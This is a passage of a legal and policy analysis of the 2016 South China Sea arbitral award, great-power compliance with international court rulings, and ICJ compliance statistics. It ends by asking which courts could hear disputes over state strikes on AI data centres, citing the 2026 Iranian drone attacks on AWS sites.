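The tribunal would not call China's work on the artificial islands military when China's own leaders denied that it was, even though the islands had runways and harbours that armed forces could use. China had repeatedly said that the islands were mainly for civilian purposes, and in September 2015 President Xi Jinping said that China did not intend to militarise them. In June 2016 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016) admitted to placing defence installations on the islands but said they had "nothing whatsoever to do with" militarisation.

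The tribunal based its decision about the shoal on the forces present there, but it based its decision about the islands largely on China's public description of its work. Relying on public descriptions is fair to a claimant, because a state should not be able to call its work civilian in public and military in court. But it also lets a state strengthen its objection to jurisdiction by openly declaring a military purpose.

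A later tribunal divided a single incident into military and non-military parts. Russian forces stopped and seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait on 25 November 2018. The tribunal held in 2022 that the confrontation at sea was a military activity beyond its jurisdiction, but that Russia's treatment of the ships and crews after their arrest was not a military activity. A claim under UNCLOS over a naval attack on an undersea cable serving a data centre would probably fail if the attacking state had excluded disputes over military activities.

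### China's refusal and the American walkout

The United States left the *Nicaragua* case only after losing on jurisdiction, while China rejected the proceedings from the first month and never appeared. China thus avoided the kind of criticism the ICJ made of the United States for contesting jurisdiction and then leaving. This made little legal difference, because under Article 296 of UNCLOS the award binds both parties whether or not they took part.

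China lost more influence over the bench by not participating than the United States did. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, continued to sit in *Nicaragua* after his government withdrew from the case, and Washington could cite his dissent. China appointed no arbitrator in the South China Sea case, and both awards were unanimous. An arbitrator appointed by China might at least have put its case in a dissent.

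China's exclusion of military activities still applied even though China did not take part, just as the United States' reservation on multilateral treaties had still applied in its absence. Both governments also argued their cases outside the courtroom, but China began earlier. It issued its position paper before the tribunal had ruled on anything, and its ambassadors sent the arbitrators six letters.

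The United States and China also had different options for avoiding another case. The United States could end its optional-clause declaration and lose only its access to the Court under that clause. China has already excluded every category of dispute that Article 298 allows. To escape the rest of the compulsory system, it would have to leave UNCLOS, with a year's notice, and give up its rights as a party to the treaty on which it bases much of its claim to fish and seabed resources.

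## What the South China Sea award has changed since 2016

China stayed in UNCLOS after the tribunal ruled against it on 12 July 2016, but it still treats the award as void. Other governments can rely on the tribunal's findings whether or not China complies, and the Philippines can press the award, or agree to play it down, when it bargains with Beijing.

### Compliance, finding by finding

Chinese officials reject the whole award, so anyone measuring compliance has to look at what China's ships and dredgers do. Ku and Mirasola (2016) did this in a chart for the legal site Lawfare, dated 31 October. In the introduction, reprinted in the Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs' *Tracking China's Compliance with the South China Sea Arbitral Award*, they argued that China's promise to ignore the award did not prove that China was breaching every part of it.

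Three years after the ruling, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a research programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, published a fuller scorecard, *Failing or Incomplete*. AMTI picked eleven findings that China could act on, compared each with China's recent conduct, and found that China complied with two.

| Finding | Compliance in 2019 | AMTI's main reason |
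|---|---|---|
| China has no historic rights beyond its UNCLOS zones | No | China still claimed them |
| Scarborough Shoal and the Spratlys have no EEZ or continental shelf | Unclear | China had not said which islands its claimed zones came from |
| Second Thomas Shoal is in the Philippine EEZ | No | Chinese patrols, and harassment of a supply mission in May 2018 |
| China occupied Mischief Reef illegally | No | China kept its base there |
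| China illegally blocked Philippine use of the seabed at Reed Bank | No | China still blocked oil and gas exploration |
| China's fishing ban violated Philippine rights | No | China still declared a ban every summer |
| China failed to stop its boats from fishing in the Philippine EEZ | No | Hundreds of boats operated under coastguard supervision |
| China illegally blocked Filipino fishing at Scarborough Shoal | Yes | Filipinos could fish around the outside of the reef |
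| China let its crews harvest endangered species | No | Clam boats had returned to Scarborough Shoal |
| China's island-building damaged the environment | Yes | China had finished dredging in the Spratlys by late 2016 |
| Chinese ships created a risk of collision | No | Similar manoeuvres continued elsewhere |

Both passing grades were generous, because Chinese ships still kept Filipinos out of the lagoon at Scarborough Shoal, and AMTI noted that China had stopped building in the Spratlys after running out of space for new landfill. The grade for Second Thomas Shoal was harsh in one respect. It relied partly on interference with supplies to the Philippine marines there, and the tribunal had declined jurisdiction over that issue.

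### Scarborough Shoal, Second Thomas Shoal and Antelope Reef

China could not be called compliant with the award at Scarborough Shoal today. Its patrols maintained an "unprecedented" presence there for nearly all of 2025, according to an analysis by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) reported in Chen's *China's presence at Scarborough Shoal in South China Sea 'unprecedented' in 2025*. In August 2025, a Chinese navy ship and a Chinese coastguard ship collided near the shoal while chasing a Philippine patrol vessel. The next month, China announced a national nature reserve there, which the Philippines called a "clear pretext for occupation".

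In late May 2026 a floating platform appeared at the shoal, which the Philippines calls Bajo de Masinloc. Daily Tribune's *Chinese floating structure moved inside Bajo de Masinloc, says PCG* (2026) reports the Philippine Coast Guard's account that satellite images first showed the platform on 25 May, that a Philippine aircraft crew saw six people aboard and an antenna on a nearby rock on 30 May, and that boats moved the platform into the lagoon the next day. The Straits Times' *Satellite images show suspected structure at disputed South China Sea atoll* (2026) reports that images obtained by Reuters also showed a barrier across the lagoon entrance on 27 and 29 May.

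Manila protested against the platform. China said marine scientists had put it there temporarily to take samples and monitor the reef, according to *Alleged 'new structure' on China's Huangyan Dao is a temporary research facility* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Huangyan Dao is China's name for Scarborough Shoal. The platform does not in itself breach the award, which left ownership of the shoal open, but shutting out Filipino fishermen does.

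On 17 June 2024, Chinese coastguard crews in inflatable boats blocked Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal (pictured in Connaroe, *10 Years On*, 2026). The following month the two governments reached a provisional arrangement on supplying the Philippine marines there, which eased the worst of the pressure but did not settle whose waters these were. In May 2026, *The South China Sea Award at 10* (Bautista, 2026) still listed the shoal among the places with recent incidents.

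China has also resumed building islands on a large scale, at Antelope Reef in the Paracels. *The 2016 Arbitration* (Hemmings, 2026) cites an AMTI estimate of 1,490 acres (about six square kilometres), which would make the reef China's largest outpost in the South China Sea. The dredging does not breach the award, because the tribunal ruled on seven reefs in the Spratlys and the Philippines does not claim the Paracels. However, the environmental duties that the tribunal applied in the Spratlys also bind China in the Paracels. China did most of the work on its big Spratly runways before the July 2016 ruling, although Hemmings presents them as a response to it.

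China would probably keep just one of its two passes on AMTI's test. It would still pass on island-building in the Spratlys, but only because it had already finished building there.

### Duterte's bargain

Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines twelve days before the tribunal ruled in his country's favour. He set the award aside in talks with Beijing, hoping for Chinese loans and infrastructure. Those hopes were still unfulfilled when the Singapore-based site Fulcrum published its account of his policy, *The Philippines and the South China Sea Arbitration Award*.

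By late 2016 Chinese ships were letting Filipinos fish around the outside of Scarborough Shoal. Duterte later said that he and President Xi Jinping had made a secret verbal deal, under which he would tolerate Chinese fishing in the Philippine EEZ in return. AMTI pointed out that, in effect, China would comply with one of the award's findings in exchange for being allowed to ignore another.

In November 2018 China and the Philippines signed a memorandum on oil and gas. Gupta (2021), in *The South China Sea Arbitration Award Five Years Later*, considered this China's most important concession, because a Chinese company working under a Philippine service contract would mean China implicitly accepted that the resources belonged to the Philippines. Gupta gave Duterte much of the credit for China's restraint, but thought China would never have conceded so much if the tribunal had not ruled so heavily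 for Manila. On this view, the award gave the Philippines leverage, and Duterte gained a concession by not pressing China to comply with it.

But the memorandum expressly protected both sides' legal positions, and the companies never signed a contract. The Philippines ended the talks in June 2022. Chinese pressure had also grown while Duterte was in office. A Chinese boat sank a Filipino fishing boat at Reed Bank in June 2019, and in March 2021 the Philippines reported about 220 Chinese vessels at Whitsun Reef, inside its EEZ.

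Gupta noticed that China was treating Vietnam and Malaysia, which had won no award and made no such bargain, worse than the Philippines. Chinese ships surveyed parts of both countries' continental shelves in 2019 and 2020. This fits his argument, but the comparison covers only three countries over a few years. China also had other reasons to court Duterte, who was trying to loosen the Philippines' alliance with the United States.

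### The revival under Duterte and Marcos

Duterte's government began to revive the award before he left office, though not consistently. In September 2020 he told the UN General Assembly that the award was part of international law and that no passing government could abandon it. In May 2021 he called it a piece of paper that he would throw in the wastebasket. The next month his foreign secretary, Teodoro Locsin, said in an anniversary message that the award had "conclusively settled" the status of historic rights and maritime entitlements (American Rhetoric, *Statement on the 5th Anniversary of the Issuance of the Award*, 2021).

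Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who succeeded Duterte in June 2022, has made the award central to Philippine policy. His government films encounters with Chinese ships and publishes the footage, a practice it calls "assertive transparency". In November 2024 he signed a law defining the country's maritime zones in line with the award. Two days later China published baselines, the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea, around Scarborough Shoal.

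On 10 July 2026 Marcos told diplomats in Manila that the award was "not just an abstract triumph of jurisprudence" but a matter of protecting people's lives and livelihoods (Marcos 2026, *Speech by President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. at the Diplomatic Reception*). His foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, said at the same event that the award was not open to negotiation or compromise (Teng-Westergaard 2026, *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling*). The post office issued stamps inscribed "Final & Binding". Bautista thinks the government still has practical work to do, including bringing its fisheries rules and administrative practice into line with the tribunal's findings.

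A few weeks earlier, Guo Wei, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Manila, had asked what the Philippines had gained in ten years and whether the situation at sea had become more stable or more tense (Global Times, *Philippine side hypes up South China Sea arbitration again*, 2026). His questions are fair because Filipino fishermen had better access to Scarborough Shoal in 2019, when their president said little about the award, than they have now. But that access depended on China's goodwill, and China could withdraw it at any time. Under Marcos, the Philippines has mainly gained diplomatic support and defence cooperation from third countries.

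*The South China Sea Award China Could Have Absorbed*, published by the National Maritime Foundation, an Indian think tank, applies Guo's question to China. It argues that China could have complied selectively without giving up much, and that rejecting the award outright hardened Philippine resistance and drew outside powers into the dispute. China did comply selectively at Scarborough Shoal for a time, and relations with Manila were better in those years, though nobody can know how long that would have lasted under a different Philippine president.

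### How other governments use the award

The award binds only China and the Philippines, but other governments began citing it in diplomatic notes to the UN. In December 2019 Malaysia asked the UN commission on continental shelves to recognise its rights to seabed more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. That claim assumed that the Spratlys had no large zones of their own, as the tribunal had held. China objected the same day, and at least nine other governments responded over the next twenty months.

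Countries relied on the award to different degrees in their diplomatic notes. In May 2020 Indonesia cited it as confirming that no Spratly feature has an EEZ or continental shelf. Britain, France and Germany also cited it in a joint note that September. Vietnam based a similar argument about the islands on UNCLOS itself, without mentioning the award.

The United States initially said that the award bound both parties, but took no position on what the tribunal had decided. On 13 July 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo aligned American policy with the tribunal's main findings and called China's claims to offshore resources across most of the sea "completely unlawful". He took no side on who owned the islands. Chinese officials regularly point out that the United States is not a party to UNCLOS.

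On 12 July 2026, the award's tenth anniversary, fourteen governments called it "final, legally binding, and definitive" between China and the Philippines and urged both to abide by it. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026) lists them: Australia, Canada, Estonia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, New Zealand, the Philippines, Romania, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

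They specifically endorsed the finding that China's historic rights have no legal basis. They did not mention the tribunal's strict test for what counts as an island, which probably suited Japan and the United States because both make maritime claims around small islands.

The European Union (2026) said in a separate statement that day that the parties must respect the award and implement it fully, but it did not say whether China's claims were lawful. This was still firmer than its position in July 2016, when it went no further than acknowledging the award because some members did not want to offend China. South Korea was more cautious than the EU. Its embassy in Manila marked the anniversary by calling for peace and freedom of navigation, but did not say that the award was binding.

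China gave each of these governments much the same answer. On 14 July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the tribunal had "exceeded its authority and abused its jurisdiction" and called the award "illegal, null and void" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 14, 2026*, 2026). The ministry had singled out Japan by summoning a senior Japanese diplomat on the evening of the anniversary (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Head of the Department of Asian Affairs of the Foreign Ministry Lodges*, 2026).

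### Silence in Southeast Asia

The Philippines was the only one of ASEAN's eleven members to sign the joint statement. Three of the members that did not sign, Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam, have claims that overlap with China's, and they benefit from the tribunal's reasoning without having brought a case.

ASEAN as a body has never recognised the award. Two weeks after the ruling, ASEAN's foreign ministers could not agree to mention it in their communiqué, and Teng-Westergaard reports that one member or another vetoed every proposed reference. ASEAN decides by consensus, so China needs only one friendly government to block a common position. Hemmings names Cambodia and Laos as the members most dependent on China, but their dependence does not explain why Vietnam and Malaysia individually stayed silent. They may want to use the law without joining a public campaign led by Washington and Manila.

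### Whether the award is in the code of conduct

ASEAN and China signed a declaration in 2002 that was meant to lead to a code of conduct for the South China Sea, and they are still negotiating the code. The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026 and hoped to finish it that year. On 15 November Lazaro announced provisional agreement on about 80 per cent of the draft's paragraphs, up from about half before the Philippines took over. CNA's *ASEAN, China reach provisional agreement on 80% of South China Sea code* (2026) quotes her estimate that negotiators could have finished with another five or six months. The work now passes to Singapore, and Malaysia's prime minister said the two sides had set no new deadline.

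The 80% figure exaggerates the progress, because the paragraphs still open matter most. Lazaro listed four main issues in June, and the negotiators have since agreed on only one, how the code relates to the 2002 declaration. They have not settled whether the code will be legally binding or which waters it will cover (The Straits Times, *ASEAN, China reach provisional agreement on 80% of South China Sea code*, 2026). As of June, they had not agreed on a definition of self-restraint.

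The current draft of the ASEAN-China code of conduct probably does not mention the award, but outsiders cannot check because the parties have not published it. Lowell Bautista and Aries Arugay wrote in Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* (2026) that ASEAN had not brought the award into the drafting. In July, Victor Andres Manhit, the head of a Manila think tank, called its inclusion "unfinished business" (Sadongdong, *Gov't warned against South China Sea deal that weakens arbitral award*, 2026). The Philippine foreign ministry's November announcement, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China, ASEAN set no new deadline for S.China Sea code talks* (2026), referred to UNCLOS but not to the award.

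The same announcement said that the code would not diminish any state's rights or obligations in the South China Sea. Both countries could then sign it, with the Philippines maintaining that its rights under the award survive and China maintaining that the award created none. Such a code might still prevent collisions. But *Ten years after the arbitration* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that ASEAN can conclude a code with China only by accepting weaker rights under UNCLOS.

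### A second case that nobody has filed

As of November 2026, the Philippines had neither filed nor officially announced a second case against China. Daily Tribune's *Ex-SC justice urges new WPS case* (2026) reports that Francis Jardeleza, who was solicitor general when the Philippines brought the first case, urged the government to sue again. In November, Rommel Banlaoi, a security analyst who does not speak for the government, told a conference in China that officials were already preparing documents. He said that Marcos would have to approve any case and would probably wait, according to Global Times' *Manila's potential bid for second South China Sea legal case* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post.

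He said that the Philippines might use this case, unlike the first, to seek compensation for environmental damage and economic losses. Banlaoi called jurisdiction one of the biggest difficulties, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, and said that Philippine lawyers were still looking for the right forum. The 2006 exclusions would still keep out disputes over boundaries and military activities. A claim about damage to coral would be the easiest to bring, because the first tribunal accepted jurisdiction over that subject and found China in breach. But China could ignore an order to pay just as it has ignored the tribunal's declarations, and a new case could end the talks on a code of conduct.

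### Whether the award failed

The simplest argument that the award has failed rests on China's conduct. China still holds Mischief Reef and has tightened its control of Scarborough Shoal, so the award has not given the Philippines practical use of most of the rights it won. Owen and Guajardo (2026) take this view in *10 Years After the Permanent Court of Arbitration Ruling*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The rest of their title is "Might Makes Right in the South China Sea".

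Bautista and Arugay concede all of this but consider compliance the wrong measure. They argue that the award made UNCLOS the main framework for claims in the region and narrowed the claims a government can legally defend. They also point out that China now defends much of its position in UNCLOS terms, such as territorial seas and continental shelves, and that states put such effort into legal arguments only if they value legitimacy.

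The timing weakens their argument, because governments were already starting to frame their claims in terms of UNCLOS before the Philippines sued. Malaysia and Vietnam filed a joint claim in 2009 that treated the Spratlys as having no large maritime zones, and Indonesia rejected the nine-dash line on the basis of UNCLOS in 2010. China claimed an EEZ and continental shelf for the Spratlys in a 2011 note. The award more plausibly strengthened this trend than started it, by giving governments an authoritative ruling to cite, as Indonesia did in 2020. China's protests are also ambiguous evidence, because it would have reason to answer a joint statement by the United States and Japan even if it cared nothing for the law.

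Better evidence would come from choices that require some sacrifice from a government. If Vietnam or Malaysia cited the award by name while Chinese ships were obstructing its oil exploration, or brought its own case, that would support Bautista and Arugay much more strongly than another statement from distant allies. So would a Chinese company's agreement to drill at Reed Bank under a Philippine licence. The opposite view would gain support if Southeast Asian governments began asking China's permission to drill on their own continental shelves, or accepted a code that gave China a veto over their choice of foreign partners. Gupta reported in 2021 that China was pressing for a provision in the code to steer those governments away from international oil companies and towards Chinese ones.

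## How often great powers comply with international rulings

The day before the tribunal issued its South China Sea award, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison predicted in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016) that China would reject the ruling, as other great powers had done in similar cases. He wrote that none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had "ever accepted any international court's ruling" that they believed infringed their "sovereignty or national security interests". He also wrote that none had ever complied with a Permanent Court of Arbitration ruling on the law of the sea.

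The narrower claim rested on two awards, one against Britain and one against Russia. The broader claim is hard to test because of the words "in their view". Whenever a government complies, a defender of the claim can reply that the government never thought its sovereignty was at stake. A fair test is whether a government ever objected on grounds of sovereignty or security, lost, and then complied.

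### Rulings that great powers obeyed

By that test the broader claim is false. Britain detained Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, for six years while it tried to deport him to India as a threat to national security. In November 1996 the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European governments, ruled that he faced a real risk of ill-treatment in India and that security concerns could not outweigh it. Britain released him the same day, and in 1997 Parliament created a special tribunal to review such cases.

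France and Britain both claimed the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets near Jersey, and in 1953 the ICJ unanimously awarded them to Britain. France accepted the ruling, but it had agreed to submit the dispute to the court, and almost nobody lived on the islets.

France also paid compensation for an act of sabotage. In July 1985 its agents blew up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. France and New Zealand asked the UN Secretary-General to rule on the dispute, and in 1986 he required France to apologise, pay $7 million and keep two of the agents on a Pacific island for three years. France paid but took both agents home early, and in 1990 arbitrators held that this was a breach.

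The table sets these cases beside the better-known refusals, but it is not a full count. Allison and Webb classified one case differently. Allison treated Britain's marine reserve around the Chagos Islands as defiance of a 2015 award, while Webb, in *Patience and Perseverance*, listed that award among those with which the losing state appears to have complied.

| Ruling | Stake | Response | Outcome |
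|---|---|---|---|
| France, Minquiers and Ecrehos, 1953 | Ownership of islets | Complied | Islets remained British |
| France, Nuclear Tests order, 1973 | Nuclear weapons | Stayed away, kept testing, withdrew consent | Atmospheric tests ended in 1974 |
| United States, Gulf of Maine, 1984 | Fishing grounds and seabed | Complied | Boundary with Canada in force |
| United States, Nicaragua, 1986 | Covert war | Left the case, refused to comply, vetoed enforcement, withdrew consent | No reparation |
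| France, Rainbow Warrior, 1986 | Sabotage by its secret service | Paid, but brought agents home early | $7 million and an apology |
| United Kingdom, Chahal, 1996 | Deportation on security grounds | Complied | Chahal released |
| United States, Oil Platforms, 2003 | Naval attacks | Appeared throughout | Judgment required nothing |
| United States, Avena, 2004 | Death penalty | President tried to comply, then withdrew consent | Texas executed a prisoner without the required review |
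| Russia, Hoshinmaru, 2007 | Seized Japanese fishing boat | Complied | Boat released against a bond |
| United Kingdom, Chagos, 2015 | Marine reserve | Kept the reserve | Compliance disputed |
| Russia, Arctic Sunrise, 2013–2017 | Protest at an oil platform | Stayed away, ignored an interim order, rejected the award | Settled in 2019 |
| China, South China Sea, 2016 | Reefs and resources | Stayed away, rejected the award | Still holds Mischief Reef |
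| Russia, genocide case order, 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | Missed the hearing, kept fighting | Court dismissed the related claim in 2024 |
| United States, Certain Iranian Assets, 2023 | Frozen property | Appeared throughout | Compensation not yet fixed |

Great powers complied with rulings against them over a boat, a boundary or a deportation, but in none of these cases did a permanent member stop a military operation because a court had ordered it to. This is a much narrower claim than Allison's, though it is the part most relevant to a dispute over a strike.

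### Arctic Sunrise

In autumn 2013, Greenpeace activists from the Dutch-flagged ship *Arctic Sunrise* protested at an oil platform in Russia's exclusive economic zone in the Pechora Sea. Russian agents seized the ship and arrested 30 people. They faced charges including piracy and hooliganism. The Netherlands began an arbitration under UNCLOS, and Russia refused to take part.

While the parties waited for a tribunal, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release the *Arctic Sunrise* and its crew. Russia did not comply, but in December 2013 its parliament passed an amnesty for the constitution's twentieth anniversary, with a last-minute amendment that covered the charges against the crew. The ship was free to leave Murmansk in June 2014 (Oude Elferink, 2019, *Settlement of the Dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise*).

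The political scientist Richard Javad Heydarian called this informal compliance in *Can China Really Ignore International Law?*, his reply to Allison in The National Interest. The timing fits that reading, but Russia was also about to host the Winter Olympics in Sochi and had good reason to get 30 mostly foreign prisoners out of the news.

Russia relied on a declaration that excluded disputes over law enforcement from compulsory arbitration. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the arbitrators unanimously held in November 2014 that the declaration did not cover this dispute. UNCLOS allows that exclusion only for certain disputes about fishing and marine research.

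In August 2015 the tribunal ruled for the Netherlands on the merits. A coastal state may enforce its rules in a safety zone around a platform and chase an offending ship beyond it, but the chase must be continuous. The Russian coastguard had interrupted its pursuit, so it needed Dutch consent to board. In July 2017 the tribunal set damages at €5.4 million, and Russia rejected that decision as well.

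Officials then negotiated through 2018 and into 2019. Foreign ministers Sergei Lavrov and Stef Blok signed a joint statement in Helsinki on 17 May 2019 (Raam op Rusland, *Russian-Dutch settlement on Arctic Sunrise is a recognition of international law*). The two governments kept the details confidential, but Greenpeace said it would receive €2.7 million, half the award (The Moscow Times, *Russia to Award $3M to Greenpeace in Settlement*, 2019).

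The statement reserves both sides' legal positions, so Russia never accepted the award. Yet Oude Elferink found that the statement borrows some of the tribunal's language. Under both texts, a coastal state "should tolerate some level of nuisance" from protests at sea, and its response must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The statement leaves out the rule on pursuit, the point on which Russia had lost.

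Greenpeace's *Settlement of the Arctic Sunrise case between the Netherlands and Russia* welcomed the settlement statement as confirming the substance of the ruling. That is fair for the limits on policing protests, where the statement largely follows the ruling, but not for the finding on pursuit. Unlike the ruling, the statement also does not link protest to the freedom of navigation. Oude Elferink thinks Russia probably sees the statement as vindicating its right to act against activists who threaten its economic interests.

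Russia's conduct supported Allison when he wrote in 2016. The later settlement counts only partly against his narrower claim, because Russia reportedly paid half the award and conceded no legal point. The settlement suggests that an award can help a claimant even when the other state boycotts the case, since the Netherlands had a sum and a set of findings to bargain from. But the sum was tiny for Russia, and the prisoners had been home for more than five years by then. Oude Elferink thought it highly unlikely that the settlement could serve as a template for the dispute over Flight MH17, in which 298 people died.

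### Whether the Nicaragua judgment influenced Congress

The United States never paid Nicaragua under the 1986 judgment, but the ruling may still have influenced US policy through domestic politics. Paul Reichler, an American lawyer who represented Nicaragua, has credited the case with helping to turn Congress against the contras. Reagan administration officials maintained that their policy was lawful and that the Court had no authority to judge it.

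Some of the chronology supports Reichler. The day after Nicaragua sued in April 1984, the Senate voted 84–12 for a non-binding resolution against funding the mining of Nicaragua's ports. In October, five months after the Court's interim order, Congress cut off military aid. In February 1988 the House of Representatives voted 219–211 to reject Reagan's request for another $36 million. After that, Congress approved only non-military aid.

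The votes closest to the judgment are evidence for the opposite view. In March 1986, three months before the judgment, the Senate approved $100 million for the contras by 53 votes to 47. The House voted 221–209 in favour two days before the Court ruled. In August, seven weeks after the ruling, the Senate approved the money again by the same margin as in March, and Congress completed the package in October. The 1984 votes came before any judgment on the merits, and many senators were angry that the CIA had not properly told their intelligence committee about the mining.

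Other events explain the 1988 vote better. In November 1986 the Democrats won control of the Senate, and the administration admitted that officials had funded the contras with money diverted from secret arms sales to Iran. In August 1987 five Central American presidents signed a peace plan, which gave wavering members an alternative to more fighting.

Still, the administration's support in the House fell by only ten votes between June 1986 and February 1988. Even a minor influence could have decided the result with a change that small, so it is hard to rule out that the judgment had an effect. It probably gave existing opponents a better argument. Stronger evidence of an effect would be statements by members who backed the aid in 1986, opposed it in 1988 and cited the Court as a reason.

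The National Interest goes further and treats American aid to Violeta Chamorro's government after 1990 as compensation for Nicaragua, though Washington had its own reasons to help a government it preferred.

### Published counts of compliance with ICJ judgments

Studies of the ICJ's whole record find more compliance than great powers have shown in wartime. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, reviewed final judgments after *Nicaragua* and summarised earlier counts by the judge Shigeru Oda and the scholars Constanze Schulte and Colter Paulson. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, covered much the same period as Llamzon, while *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* also included the ICJ's predecessor. Webb's count is the most recent.

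| Count | Sample | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oda (2000) | 47 completed ICJ cases, 1946–1999 | Whether judgments in cases brought by one side had a "meaningful result" | Seven did before 1976; the losing states did not comply with the two later merits judgments |
| Schulte (2004) | 27 cases with a merits judgment requiring action, 1946–2003 | Whether the state carried out the judgment, whatever its motive | "Generally satisfactory" |
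| Paulson (2004) | Final judgments, 1987–2003 | Accepting the judgment as final and performing it reasonably and in good faith | No direct defiance; five judgments with weaker compliance |
| Llamzon | Final judgments after *Nicaragua* | Whether the state's later conduct followed the judgment, despite any defiant rhetoric | Substantial compliance with almost all |
| Jones | Merits judgments after *Nicaragua* | Whether a state deliberately and persistently rejected the judgment | Substantial compliance, no such rejection |
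| *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* | 29 decisions to May 2007 | Whether both sides carried out the decision | 25 yes, 3 after a further appeal, 1 no |
| Webb | 20 final ICJ judgments over a decade | Paulson's test | 5 full, 4 partial, 4 none, 5 requiring nothing |

Webb's categories add up to 18 judgments, not 20. Of the 13 that required something of the losing states, those states complied fully with five (38 per cent) and at least partly with nine (69 per cent). She found a much better record under UNCLOS, where states appear to have complied in 14 of 15 cases, with China the exception.

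States obey the ICJ's interim orders less often. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* puts compliance at about half since the Court declared such orders binding in 2001, and says the rate is falling. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) gives a similar figure but adds that states have always complied when the Court required them to report what they had done. Filing a report takes little effort, and a state can file one while continuing the conduct the Court told it to stop.

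Compliance is hard to score when an order has several parts. The 2008 order in the *Avena* dispute covered five prisoners, and Texas executed only one of them before the Court ruled. One coder could call this a breach and another could call it partial compliance. *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ*, a Leiden University dataset covering May 1947 to December 2023, at least lets other researchers check such choices.

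### Why the rates say little about great powers

Many of the Court's cases concern borders, where both governments may want a settled line more than a few extra kilometres of land. Ginsburg and McAdams (2004) argue in *Adjudicating in anarchy* that states comply without sanctions because a ruling helps them coordinate when each would rather avoid a continuing conflict. A government that has decided to bomb a facility or invade a neighbour usually isn't trying to coordinate with the other state, so it lacks this reason to comply.

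Llamzon found that the basis of the Court's jurisdiction, including whether states had agreed to bring the particular case, was a poor predictor of compliance. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) compared Nigeria's compliance in its dispute with Cameroon with Colombia's refusal in its dispute with Nicaragua, and found that the obligations and precision of earlier treaties explained the difference better than compulsory jurisdiction or ease of implementation. The compliance rate can also be lower because neighbours often settle their easiest disputes without a court, so the cases that reach one tend to be harder.

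Compliance figures omit many of the disputes most relevant to a strike. The Court found that it lacked jurisdiction over Yugoslavia's cases about the NATO bombing and Ukraine's claim about the invasion. Schulte's 27 cases exclude *Oil Platforms* because the judgment required nothing of the United States. Other victims may not sue if they expect the defendant to ignore the ruling.

Compliance counts also depend on when they are made. Webb put *Certain Iranian Assets* among the judgments with no compliance because she had found no reports of compensation talks by October 2023, but the Court had given the parties until March 2025 to agree. She counted Uganda as fully compliant after it had paid the first of five annual instalments to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Albania's refusal to pay Britain for the Corfu Channel damage was a standard example of non-compliance for decades, until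 the two countries carried out a settlement in 1996, 47 years after the judgment on responsibility.

Smaller states also defy international courts. Llamzon lists six cases of open refusal up to 1986. France and the United States account for one each, and Albania, Iceland and Iran account for the other four. Britain or the United States was a claimant in each of those four. France's refusal and one of Iran's concerned interim orders, so the list mixes two kinds of ruling.

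For years after *Nicaragua*, scholars could say that no state had openly defied a final ICJ judgment. No final judgment in that period had ordered a permanent member of the Security Council to stop using force, so the claim was never tested where defiance was most likely. The claim no longer holds even for other states, because Kenya rejected the Court's 2021 ruling on its sea border with Somalia.

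In *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026) warn that compliance is under growing pressure as states turn to the Court over conflicts such as those in Gaza and Ukraine. If such cases make up a larger share of its work, the compliance rate could fall even if no government becomes more willing to defy a ruling.

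## Which courts could hear a dispute over a strike on an AI facility

On Sunday 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Two of the three zones in the company's UAE region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the strikes the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

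*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) dates the strikes to 2 March, while UNIDIR and Tom's Hardware date them to 1 March, which is probably right. On Sunday 1 March, Amazon reported only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at a UAE site. It first blamed drones in a notice on Monday afternoon, Pacific time, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

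Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". UNIDIR found no public information showing whether they did. Hickey and colleagues write that American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, so a great power may already have carried out such a strike.

A year earlier, in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which described such attacks as a form of deterrence. The paper argues that a state that saw a rival close to AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project, and that the threat of sabotage would discourage all states from seeking dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy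 with nuclear deterrence. The possible measures it lists include spying, covert sabotage, cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. If governments behave as the paper predicts, a strike may well be carried out by one great power against another's AI facility.

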